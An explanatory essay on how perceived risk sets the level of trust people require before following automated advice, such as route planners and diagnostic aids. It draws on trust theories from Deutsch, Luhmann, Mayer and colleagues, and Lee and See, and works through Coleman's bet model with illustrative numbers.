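# How Perceived Risk Sets the Trust People Need Before Relying on Automated Advice

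## Trust, reliance and automated advice: what the words mean

Automated advice is a recommendation that a machine produces and that a person may follow, change or ignore. Drivers get it from route planners, doctors from diagnostic aids, and many people now get it from chatbots. Psychologists and engineers have long studied when people act on such advice, and most use the word "trust" to explain it. The word has several meanings, and mixing them up has caused much confusion in the research.

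A driver on a Sunday outing follows her route planner down a road she has never used. If the planner is wrong, she loses twenty minutes. A week later, she is driving her father to hospital with chest pains when the planner again directs her down an unfamiliar road, and this time she stays on the main road. Nothing has changed her opinion of the planner, but she has more to lose if it is wrong.

Her *held trust* is the trust she has in the planner now, and her *required trust* is the least trust at which she would rely on its advice, given the risk she sees. On Sunday her held trust was above her required trust. On the way to hospital her required trust is higher than her held trust, and the difference is her *trust shortfall*. If she scored both out of ten, her held trust might be six on both days and her required trust three on Sunday and eight on the hospital run, giving a shortfall of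 two on that trip. The scores are illustrative and the labels are plain-English shorthand, but the idea that people rely when trust exceeds perceived risk runs through the main theories of trust. *Perceived risk* is her own judgement of how likely and how bad the losses could be. The *stakes* are what she actually stands to gain or lose. If her father only has indigestion, the stakes are low even though the perceived risk is high.

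### Two definitions of trust

If asked on the way to hospital, the driver would probably still say that she trusts her route planner. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses almost the same case, a motorist who speaks well of the navigation system but sticks to the usual route, to argue that the word "trust" is being used with two meanings. It traces the confusion to the two papers that researchers on trust in AI cite most often for a definition.

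Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable, in this account, means having something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking the risk. They also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that gives employees no reason to trust him.

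*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, though Lee and See had autopilots and factory controllers in mind. They borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude because workload, self-confidence and other factors also affect what people intend and do, and defining trust as an intention or behaviour would make its effect hard to separate from theirs. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

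Wisniewski and colleagues connect the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk and so arrives at the willingness. This fits the driver, whose attitude to the planner was the same on both days while her willingness to follow it changed. But Mayer and colleagues wrote that people compare "trust" with perceived risk, so Wisniewski and colleagues have to read "trust" there as "perceived trustworthiness" for their account to work. The attitude is more useful for a comparison with risk because it can stay the same while the risk changes. Held trust is therefore an attitude in Lee and See's sense.

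### Reliance, and getting it wrong

Reliance is the act of following advice. It can occur without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing. People may also accept a machine's advice despite reservations about the system, according to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

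*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and uses the standard terms. A person *over-relies* when she accepts incorrect advice and *under-relies* when she rejects correct advice. Lee and See use the older, broader terms *misuse* and *disuse*, and give real cases of both. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

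Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's attitude of trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also use *resolution* for how closely trust follows differences in capability. A driver whose trust barely changes when an excellent planner replaces a poor one has poor resolution, even if her trust suits one of the two.

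Calibrated trust does not guarantee correct reliance every time. If the planner is right about nine roads in ten and the driver believes exactly that, her trust is well calibrated. But if she always follows its advice, she still over-relies on it for the tenth road. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a driver may also judge the planner accurately but underrate her own knowledge of the traffic, and so follow a route she should have refused.

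It helps to measure capability, trust and reliance separately. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game to do this in *Quantifying Calibration*. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to an automated partner, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. After every 20 pieces, the belt stops and players rate their trust in the partner. A player might rate a 50 per cent partner at 70 out of 100 but give it only 30 per cent of the work. She would be overtrusting the partner and under-using it at the same time, which could not be seen from a single score for "trust".

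### How researchers measure reliance

In most experiments, a participant makes a judgement, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgement. AI researchers adopted this two-step pattern from studies of human advisers, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 use some version of it.

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Its weakness is coincidence. A doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis before the diagnostic aid displayed the same one counts as agreeing, though the advice changed nothing. Some researchers therefore count how often people change their decision after seeing the advice, a measure they call the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate,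 since both leave out whether the advice was correct. A newer approach, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, looks only at cases where the first decision and the advice differ in correctness:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Relied on the advice correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-relied |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-relied |
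| Right | Wrong | Right | Relied on herself correctly |

A *choice between advisers* gives another kind of evidence. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasons match their own in different ways. In other experiments, people choose between an adviser's judgment and their own. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people chose between an algorithm's forecast and their own. Such choices are easy to score, but because participants must pick one option, a person who barely prefers the algorithm looks the same as one who would stake a great deal on it.

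When the judgement is a number, researchers can do better. They compute the *weight on advice* (many papers write "weight of advice"):

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a participant estimating the flight distance between two cities. The participant guesses 400 km, receives advice of 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight given to the advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5, so the participant moved halfway towards it. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it. People occasionally move past the advice, which gives a weight above 1, and researchers commonly reduce those values to 1. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

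People usually give advice modest weight. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, and put the typical weight in earlier work at around 0.3. They regard 0.5 as the rational figure, because averaging independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. AI advice can receive similar weight. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave one AI adviser an average weight of 0.38 when they saw its recommendation alone.

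An average of 0.3 can mislead, however. Love and colleagues point out that a person who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and copies it the other 30 per cent also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display over many trials, each time with a recommendation from a bot. When the researchers plotted each person's answers separately, simple averaging was the most common pattern, so at least in that task the mean described something people actually did.

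Love and colleagues call the weight on advice a measure of trust, but it measures behaviour, which can have different causes. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out that when the decision to rely is yes or no, one person may accept a recommendation because she thinks highly of the system and another may accept it while thinking poorly of it, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. Questionnaires get closer to the attitude, but Stites and colleagues note that many of them mix items about attitude with items about intention. An experimenter who wants to test a comparison between held and required trust needs both behavioural measures and questionnaires.

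### Where held trust comes from

Two people can trust the same route planner to very different degrees. In an influential review, Hoff and Bashir sort the reasons into three layers, summarised in *Do you still trust me?* by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to be willing to be vulnerable to automation. According to Goroza and colleagues, the review lists its sources as culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* is that willingness in a specific context. *Learned trust* comes from past and present experience with the system. Disposition matters most before a person has used the system, when they have little else to go on.

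Gibson and colleagues' own experiment shows that learned trust changes with experience. They had 49 students lend real money over several rounds to a partner, either a human or a small humanoid robot, who ran a virtual maze to earn more. For three rounds the partner paid back what it had promised, and the students' trust ratings rose by about 0.27 points a round. When the partner then paid back less than promised, the ratings dropped by about 1.06 points, roughly twice what they had gained. These figures average over human and robot partners, and a borrower breaking a promise differs from an adviser making an error, so the experiment is better evidence that experience changes trust than of how much a bad recommendation would change it.

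The situational layer of trust is easily confused with reliance. A common illustration, which appears in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), is an operator who relies on automation more when the workload is overwhelming. That operator may trust the machine no more than before and simply be too busy to do the task manually. Hoff and Bashir also count perceived risk among the situational influences on trust, which complicates the hospital drive. Fear of arriving late might raise the trust the driver requires, lower the trust she has, or do both, and her staying on the main road is consistent with all three.

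### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) set out this objection in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, and one critic calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". On this view, genuine trust is a relationship between people, and it requires that the trusted party can be moved by good will or can respond to obligations. A person who relies on a chair may be hurt and annoyed if it collapses, but the chair has not betrayed her. Proponents argue that an AI system also lacks the motives that trust depends on, so people can only rely on it. Mayer and colleagues' definition gives the objection some support, because it limits trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition.

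Everett and colleagues reply that, even if the philosophers are right, whether people treat AI systems as things to trust is a separate question that experiments can answer. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". This doesn't show whether the participants were speaking correctly, and Everett and colleagues allow that "I trust the AI" may strictly be a conceptual mistake.

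The comparison with risk holds either way. It requires that a person have some degree of confidence in the adviser and that the risk affect how much confidence is enough, but the adviser doesn't need to have good will. Even with the chair, a person's confidence that it will hold is different from the act of sitting down, and she may be confident enough to sit on it but not to stand on it to change a light bulb. A philosopher who dislikes the word "trust" can replace "held trust" with "held confidence" throughout without changing any prediction about when people follow advice.

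The dispute does matter for what held trust depends on. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. They argue that people can place moral trust in a machine even if it is not a moral agent. If so, people who catch a chatbot in a falsehood may lose more trust in it than its error rate alone would justify.

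## Why theories of trust make it depend on risk

Psychologists and sociologists linked trust to risk decades before people could ask chatbots for advice. They were writing about trust in people such as babysitters, business partners and managers, and they disagreed about how the link works. Some held that trust exists only where a person has something to lose. Others held that people weigh trust against risk when deciding whether to rely on someone. The difference matters for automated advice because the two views lead to different predictions about what people will do when a decision becomes more serious but the machine's advice is no better or worse.

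### Deutsch: more to lose than to gain

Much of the later work on trust starts from a definition that the psychologist Morton Deutsch published in 1958. Under it, a person trusts in an event when she expects it to happen and acts on that expectation, although she would lose more by being wrong than gain by being right. Deutsch's example was a couple who hire a babysitter so they can have an evening out, even though the harm if the sitter neglected the child would be far worse than staying home.

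Suppose the side road on the Sunday outing would save the driver five minutes if the planner is right and delay her by twenty if it is wrong. Taking that road is an act of trust in Deutsch's sense. If the road could save her an hour and delay her by only five minutes, she would have little to lose by taking it, whatever she thought of the planner. Deutsch's definition also requires an act, which Lee and See's does not.

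Deutsch's condition defines which choices involve trust, but not how much trust each one needs. At most, it implies that someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should go ahead only if they think success is more likely than failure.

Summaries of Deutsch's definition can easily leave out the unequal stakes. FORRT's *Trust*, an entry in an online glossary for researchers, gives the definition as an expectation that brings good consequences if fulfilled and bad ones if not. Under that version, even a bet with little to lose calls for trust. The entry also describes how Deutsch studied trust with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A player who cooperates alone does worst, so cooperating looks like trust. But Mayer and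 colleagues pass on a warning from two other psychologists, Kee and Knox, that a player stuck in such a game may have motives quite different from trust.

### Luhmann: acting without knowing enough

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a substitute for knowledge that people cannot get. Far more things could happen than ever will, and anyone who tried to consider them all would never act. In *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), a revised translation of work that first appeared in English in 1979, he argues that trust lets people "prune the future" to a manageable size. The driver cannot inspect the side road for fallen trees or closed bridges. When she trusts the planner, she stops considering them, although they remain possible. If she knew the road was clear, she would not need to trust the planner. *Why We Need a History of Trust*, published in Reviews in History, describes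 the same moment from the point of view of the person deciding, who at some point has to stop gathering information and go by what she knows and how she feels.

Luhmann's 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) separates trust from confidence. People are confident when they don't consider an alternative, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose one course over another although someone may let them down, as when they buy a used car. When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves, but when trust fails, they regret their own choice. Luhmann therefore uses "risk" only for losses that depend on a person's own decision and calls the rest dangers.

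Many drivers follow a route planner out of habit and never think of another road. Luhmann would call this confidence. If chest pains make a driver think of the main road instead, following the planner becomes a question of trust. Similarly, Luhmann argues that elections turn some of people's confidence in politicians into trust by giving them a choice. If the same happens with machines, higher stakes may not only raise the trust a person requires but also prompt her to start comparing options. Luhmann's essay is conceptual, so this hypothesis still needs to be tested in experiments.

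Two claims in Luhmann's essay fit the hospital drive badly. He adopts Deutsch's condition that a person must have more to lose than to gain, and argues that without it a decision would be "a question of rational calculation". But insurers make calculations under that condition every day, so it does not separate trust from calculation. Luhmann also claims that someone who refrains from acting runs no risk, yet he counts missed early medical treatment among the harms of too little trust. The driver cannot refrain, because ignoring the planner means choosing the main road, which can go wrong too.

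### The 1995 model, step by step

Mayer and colleagues arranged these ideas into a sequence of causes. Their article makes six propositions about trust between two particular parties in an organisation, such as a manager and an employee, and reports no experiment. They warned that the propositions might not hold elsewhere.

The sequence begins with how one party judges the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues show why one quality is not enough with the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use mistakes the employee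 confessed for the company's benefit. A kind mentor with little political sense might tell the wrong person about them and damage the employee's career.

Ability and integrity apply fairly easily to a route planner. It has ability if it finds fast roads, and a driver might doubt its integrity if she suspected it of steering her past an advertiser's restaurant. Benevolence is harder to apply, because Mayer and colleagues use the word to mean a personal attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé.

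The fourth ingredient, *propensity*, is the trusting person's stable, general willingness to trust others, the counterpart of dispositional trust in machines. Mayer and colleagues give no formula for combining the four. They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when a person can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as she sees how the other party treats her. A serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but they don't specify how low each can be before it does.

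A person deciding whether to rely on someone compares her trust in them with the risk she perceives in the situation. She takes the risk if her trust is greater and doesn't if the perceived risk is greater. For example, a supervisor hands an important account to an employee if her trust in the employee exceeds the risk she perceives.

The article describes this step as a comparison that gives a yes or a no, but a page earlier it describes the amount of trust as affecting *how much* risk a person takes. The two descriptions fit together if each degree of delegation is treated as a separate risk. The supervisor might trust the employee enough to let them write routine letters to the customer but not negotiate the price. The same reading suits machines that can take on any share of a job, like the automated partner in the conveyor-belt game that Goroza and colleagues designed.

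Finally, the outcome affects later trust by changing the person's view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity. A good outcome improves that view and a bad one damages it. Boyle and Bonacich had proposed that outcomes change trust directly. If the effect is indirect, it can depend on how the person explains the outcome. A driver who ends up in a jam may blame the planner's poor data or an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and only poor data gives her a reason to trust the planner less.

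The loop can't start until someone takes a risk. Mayer and colleagues observe that an employee may have to become vulnerable to a manager, in something like blind faith, to find out how the manager responds. Similarly, a driver who always keeps to the main road learns little about the side roads the planner suggests, so her low trust could last for years even if the planner is excellent.

### A definition of risk that leaves out the adviser

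In Mayer and colleagues' model, perceived risk is a person's belief about likely gains and losses "outside of considerations that involve the relationship with the particular trustee", the party she might trust. The perceived risk of following a planner therefore excludes the chance that the planner is wrong, which most people would include. Mayer and colleagues contrast their definition with one that Sitkin and Pablo, two management researchers, published in 1992. It defines risk as the extent of uncertainty about whether significant or disappointing outcomes of a decision will come about, which covers every source of disappointment, including the trusted party.

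The 1995 model's narrower definition of risk keeps a person's doubt about the adviser from counting twice. Suppose that on an ordinary errand the driver's trust in the planner is seven out of ten and the risk requires a trust of four, so she follows it. Then she learns that its maps of the district are two years old, and her trust drops to five. In the 1995 model she still follows it, because five is more than four. On Sitkin and Pablo's definition, the old maps also make the trip riskier. If that raises the trust she needs by two points, to six, she should refuse, because the same doubt has both lowered her trust and raised the trust she needs.

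Experimenters can make this mistake by asking "How risky would it be to follow this recommendation?", because people will include their opinion of the planner in the answer. Trust and risk will then appear to move in opposite directions partly because both measures include that opinion. A question closer to the 1995 definition would ask how much harm a wrong turn would do, or how often these roads are blocked regardless of who picks the route. So when perceived risk sets required trust, the driver has to judge the likelihood of a loss from things like the roads and the hour, because her doubts about the planner already count in her held trust. Possible gains also matter, since Mayer and colleagues hold that the chance of a good outcome changes the overall risk of a decision that could also go badly.

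One of their own examples makes the definition awkward to apply to advice. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because no other party is involved. They add that the farmer's view of the meteorologists' accuracy would affect risk perception. This treats a forecaster's reliability as part of perceived risk rather than trust, which is consistent only because the meteorologists, who do not control the rain, are not the trusted party.

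A route planner does not control the traffic, so applying the model to automated advice means treating giving advice as the action the driver depends on. The planner's accuracy is then a matter of trust, and the state of the roads a matter of risk. Lee and See's definition of trust fits this division easily.

### Risk inside trust, and risk outside it

In computer science, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires perceived risk. On their account, a person can trust an AI system only if she sees that some event could happen and would be bad for her. Their example is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. To trust the score, the officer must care whether the applicant defaults and realise that the score could be wrong.

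Jacovi and colleagues argue that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure nothing of interest, because nothing bad happens if the model is wrong. To show how common this problem is, they sorted seven collections of language tasks by how long the texts take to read and whether a wrong answer could hurt anyone. Only two or three required real effort and also carried a risk of harm, among them the task of judging from a scientific article whether a medical treatment worked. The sorting is rough, since it uses text length as a stand-in for effort. But Jacovi and colleagues concede that even an easy task can require trust if the stakes are high, so their argument about risk doesn't depend on effort.

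Mayer and colleagues disagree on the definition, writing that nobody needs to risk anything in order to trust. In their view, the driver can trust her planner while she is at home. Robbins (2016), a sociologist, goes further and treats trust as a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter. Robbins lists including perceived risk in the definition as a common mistake. Held trust is compatible with both views. Whether the word "trust" applies at home is largely a matter of vocabulary, but a test in which people have nothing to lose cannot show how much trust they require when they have something to lose.

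Das and Teng (2004), who study partnerships between firms, treat trust and risk as two descriptions of the same estimate. In passages reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, they describe trust as the probability that the partner will do what one hopes, and perceived risk as the probability that the desired result will not follow. They call the two "mirror images of each other".

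If that is exactly right, the comparison in the 1995 model collapses. Let *t* be the driver's trust, as a probability. Her perceived risk is then 1 − *t*, and

*t* > 1 − *t* whenever *t* > 0.5.

Under the mirror-image formula, a driver who thinks a route planner has a 60 per cent chance of being right should follow it to a picnic and to the hospital alike, because the formula leaves out what she stands to lose. This comparison is not Das and Teng's, and they say that personal characteristics such as appetite for risk also affect what people do. They divide the risk in a partnership into two kinds. *Relational risk* is the risk that a partner does not commit or behave as expected, and *performance risk* is the risk of failure despite the partner's good intentions and efforts. A planner that favours an advertiser's road poses something like the first, and an honest planner that picks a flooded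 road poses the second. Das and Teng define both by probability and consequences, so their definitions include the stakes that the formula omits.

Experiments with money also count against treating trust and risk as strict mirror images. If trust were only an estimate of the odds, people would accept the same odds from a person as from a lottery. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) compared a game in which a stranger decides whether the player gets a good or a bad outcome with an otherwise identical game decided by chance. Each player gave the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take part. Players wanted better odds from the stranger, perhaps because being exploited feels worse than bad luck. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report that a later study only partly replicated this, and that in several of their own studies people took more risk with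 a stranger than with a gamble. Although the results point in opposite directions, people treated the stranger and the lottery differently in both sets. The partners were human, so the difference may be smaller or absent when the adviser is a route planner.

### Risk as a link or as a dial

Researchers on online shopping connected trust and risk in still other ways. In *The conceptualization of trust, risk and their electronic commerce*, Gefen, Rao and Tractinsky (2003) complained that their colleagues each described the relation between the two in their own way, ignoring earlier accounts. They also objected that colleagues treated trust and risk as having a single dimension each and overlooked whether trustworthiness is part of trust. Two statistical relations help distinguish the possible links between trust and risk.

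If perceived risk is a *mediator*, trust affects behavior by changing how risky an action seems. Trust in a shop makes buying there seem less risky, which leads people to buy. If perceived risk is a *moderator*, it affects how much trust matters. Trust has little effect on who buys a pencil but a large effect on who buys a car.

The accounts can be told apart by raising the stakes and leaving the adviser as it was:

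| Account | Trust in the adviser | Reliance on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (Mayer and colleagues) | Same | Stops for people whose trust was only just enough |
| Precondition (Jacovi and colleagues) | Becomes possible, if there was no risk before | No definite prediction |
| Mirror image (Das and Teng) | Same, if the odds are the same | Same, unless something besides the odds affects it |
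| Mediator, simplest form | Same | Falls about equally for trusting and wary people |
| Moderator, simplest form | Same | Depends more on trust, so the two groups move apart |

The comparison and the moderator are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because a comparison within each driver looks like moderation across a group. Imagine a hundred drivers whose trust in the planner varies. On a Sunday outing nearly all of them trust it enough to follow it, so knowing a driver's trust helps little in predicting what she does. As the stakes rise, some drivers no longer trust it enough, and trust begins to predict who follows it. When the stakes are extreme, hardly anyone trusts it enough, and trust stops predicting again. If higher risk only ever strengthened the effect of trust, the gap in reliance between high-trust and low-trust drivers would keep growing.

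Pavlou and Gefen found a similar pattern in online marketplaces, according to Temple University's *Professor Pavlou's article on the boundaries of trust and risk to appear* (2011). They studied the institutional structures that marketplaces set up to build trust and reduce risk. The influence of trust and risk followed an inverted U as these structures varied, and they suggested that marketplaces may have over-invested in them. This pattern would make sense if buyers weigh their trust against the risk. Few buyers would trust a seller enough with weak protection, and almost all would with strong protection, so trust would matter most in between. But the study examined the protections around a purchase, not its stakes, and other explanations could produce the same curve.

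Surveys are a weak way to choose between the accounts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Benefit in Electronic Commerce*, tested three models on answers from a web survey. If customers who trust a shop report less risk, trust may have lowered the risk they see, or feeling safe may have led them to trust it. Their answers about trust and risk may also express a single opinion of the shop, which is the double counting the 1995 definition was meant to prevent. An experiment that changes the stakes and keeps the adviser fixed is more likely to show which explanation is right.

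### Comparing things that have no common unit

In their 1995 article, Mayer and colleagues write of trust surpassing "the threshold of perceived risk", as if the two could be compared directly. They propose separate measures for trust and risk but no way of converting one into the other, which is the hard part. Suppose a driver rates her trust at 5 on a seven-point scale and the risk at 4 on another. This doesn't show that her trust exceeds the threshold, because the numbers depend on the scales. On a hundred-point scale, she might have rated the same risk at 55. The scores for the driver's hospital run avoided this problem only because they expressed the risk as required trust, on the same scale as the trust she held.

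Until someone does, the comparison is a metaphor that makes only modest testable predictions. At a fixed level of trust, more perceived risk should never make people more willing to rely, and at a fixed level of risk, more trust should never make them less willing. Many other models predict the same, including one with no threshold, in which trust increases willingness to rely and risk reduces it. The theory also becomes circular if the only evidence that a driver's trust fell short is that she refused the advice, because then no refusal could count against it.

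Wisniewski and colleagues offer one way to put perceived trustworthiness and perceived risk on a single scale. They represent both as chances of the same outcomes, such as arriving early or late. Perceived trustworthiness is what a person expects if she follows a navigation system, and perceived risk is what she expects if she does not. In one of their cases, a commuter has allowed plenty of time, and an outdated system suggests local roads that might be quicker or might be jammed. In another, an accident has blocked every lane of the motorway, and a state-of-the-art system suggests taking the next exit.

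Being late for a crucial meeting is bad on either road, so higher stakes make both options matter more and do not automatically favour ignoring the planner. The driver on the way to hospital stays on the main road if she expects it to be slow but dependable. If she knows an accident has blocked it, the same fear for her father gives her a reason to follow the planner. A model that includes only the risk of following advice would not account for this.

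The shared scale does not settle every choice. When the planner offers a good chance of arriving early and some chance of arriving very late, the decision depends on which the driver cares about more. Wisniewski and colleagues advise against trying to measure people's full set of expectations, since real perceptions may not take that form. Asking people for the lowest probability they would accept, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser do, is more practical because it gives the required confidence as a number.

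In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis returned to their 1995 model and described the level of trust as an indication of how much risk a person is willing to take. This goes some way towards giving trust and risk a common unit. It also makes the circularity worse, because trust measured by the risk someone accepts cannot explain why she accepted it. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure her willingness to take risks on one occasion and use it to predict her behaviour on another.

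The 2007 article also explained that when the risk is greater than the trust, a system of controls can close the gap by lowering perceived risk to a level where the trust is enough. The 1995 article by Mayer and colleagues had already identified a drawback of controls, which is that people may attribute good behaviour to them and learn nothing about the other party's trustworthiness. For the driver, the nearest thing to a control is a way back to the main road. If she can see on the map that the side road rejoins it after half a mile, a bad recommendation will delay her by a minute or two, and she may follow a planner that she trusts no more than she did before.

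## Working out how much trust a given risk requires

Trust and risk can be compared only when they are measured in the same unit, such as probability. Suppose a driver's trust in her route planner is the probability she gives to its advice being right. The risk then determines the lowest probability at which following the advice is worthwhile. The trust she has and the trust she needs are now both numbers between 0 and 1. This is a much narrower idea of trust than the attitude Lee and See describe, but it makes exact answers possible.

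### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman compared placing trust to placing a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon and asked him to cover a £200,000 repair bill. The manager agreed within minutes, without a contract. Coleman argued that such a decision depends on how much the person may lose, how much they may gain, and the chance of gaining.

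Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *G* the gain from following it if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong. Someone who ignores the advice gains and loses nothing. Someone who follows it gets, on average,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* gives Coleman's condition, which he repeated in 1990 in his book *Foundations of social theory*:

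*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*.

The left side is the odds that the advice is right, and the right side is the size of the loss relative to the gain. Solving for *p* turns the condition into a required level of trust:

required trust = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the planner suggests a side road that will save the driver ten minutes if it is clear and delay her by ten minutes if it is not. Her required trust is 10/20, or 0.50. Now suppose she is driving to the airport with just enough time to catch her flight by the main road. A clear side road still saves her only ten minutes, but a blocked one makes her miss the flight, which she considers as bad as losing a hundred minutes. Her required trust is 100/110, or about 0.91.

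Required trust depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. If arriving early became ten times as valuable as well, required trust would drop back to 0.50, even though more would be at stake. Deutsch's condition, that a person must have more to lose than to gain, is the same as a required trust above 0.50.

*L* is the average loss when the advice is wrong, so it accounts for the chance that a wrong turn does harm. If nine wrong turns in ten cause no delay and the tenth delays the driver by a hundred minutes, *L* is ten minutes. The planner's accuracy belongs only in *p*, because including it in *L* would count it twice.

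Coleman noted that people often know the possible loss well, the possible gain less well, and the chance of success least of all. The Hambros manager knew he could lose £200,000, but he had to guess the value of the future business he might gain from the shipowner. If he valued it at £10,000, his required trust was 0.95, which means accepting about one default in twenty. If he valued it at £2,000, his required trust was 0.99, or about one default in a hundred. Other people can influence these guesses. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing use stories to present the cost of recruiting friends and family as a benefit. If a recruit believes them, the trust she requires falls, although the recruiters are no more trustworthy.

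### When ignoring the advice is also a gamble

In Coleman's model, a person who does not trust simply walks away. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that people usually have something else they can do. Suppose the alternative is worth *A* on average. Following the advice is then better when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *A*, so

required trust = (*A* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

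James describes a model by Snijders and Keren that has the same form. When *A* is zero, the formula is the same as Coleman's. Required trust can fall to zero when the alternative is bad enough. Jøsang and Lo Presti, in *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust* (2004), imagine a person trapped by fire whose only way out is a damaged rope. If staying is as bad as falling, *A* equals −*L* and required trust is zero, so the person should take the rope however little they trust it.

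With much automated advice, the alternative is to decide alone. A doctor with a diagnostic aid has to make a diagnosis whether or not she uses the aid. Let *q* be her chance of being right alone, and suppose a right answer earns *G* and a wrong one costs *L*, whoever it came from. Her alternative is then worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. Putting that into the formula gives

required trust = *q*(*G* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*) = *q*.

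When someone must choose between their own judgement and an aid's, the stakes don't change how much trust is required, because an error does the same harm either way. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time should follow an aid that she thinks is right more than 70 per cent of the time, whether an error means a repeat appointment or a death. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), Gao and Lee's model of factory operators makes the same comparison, defining an operator's preference for automation over manual control as trust minus self-confidence. Paying participants more for correct answers, in a task where they have to answer anyway, may therefore raise the stakes without raising the trust required.

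The stakes matter again if a wrong answer costs more when it comes from the machine than when it is the doctor's own. Her hospital might punish staff for relying on a faulty aid, for example. It might instead punish them for overruling an aid that was right, which makes her own errors the expensive ones. With *q* at 0.7 and *G* at 10, the results are:

| Loss from wrong advice | Loss from own error | Required trust |
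|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.43 |

Raising both losses tenfold leaves the required trust unchanged if they are equal. It raises the required trust if following wrong advice causes the larger loss, and lowers it if the doctor's own error does.

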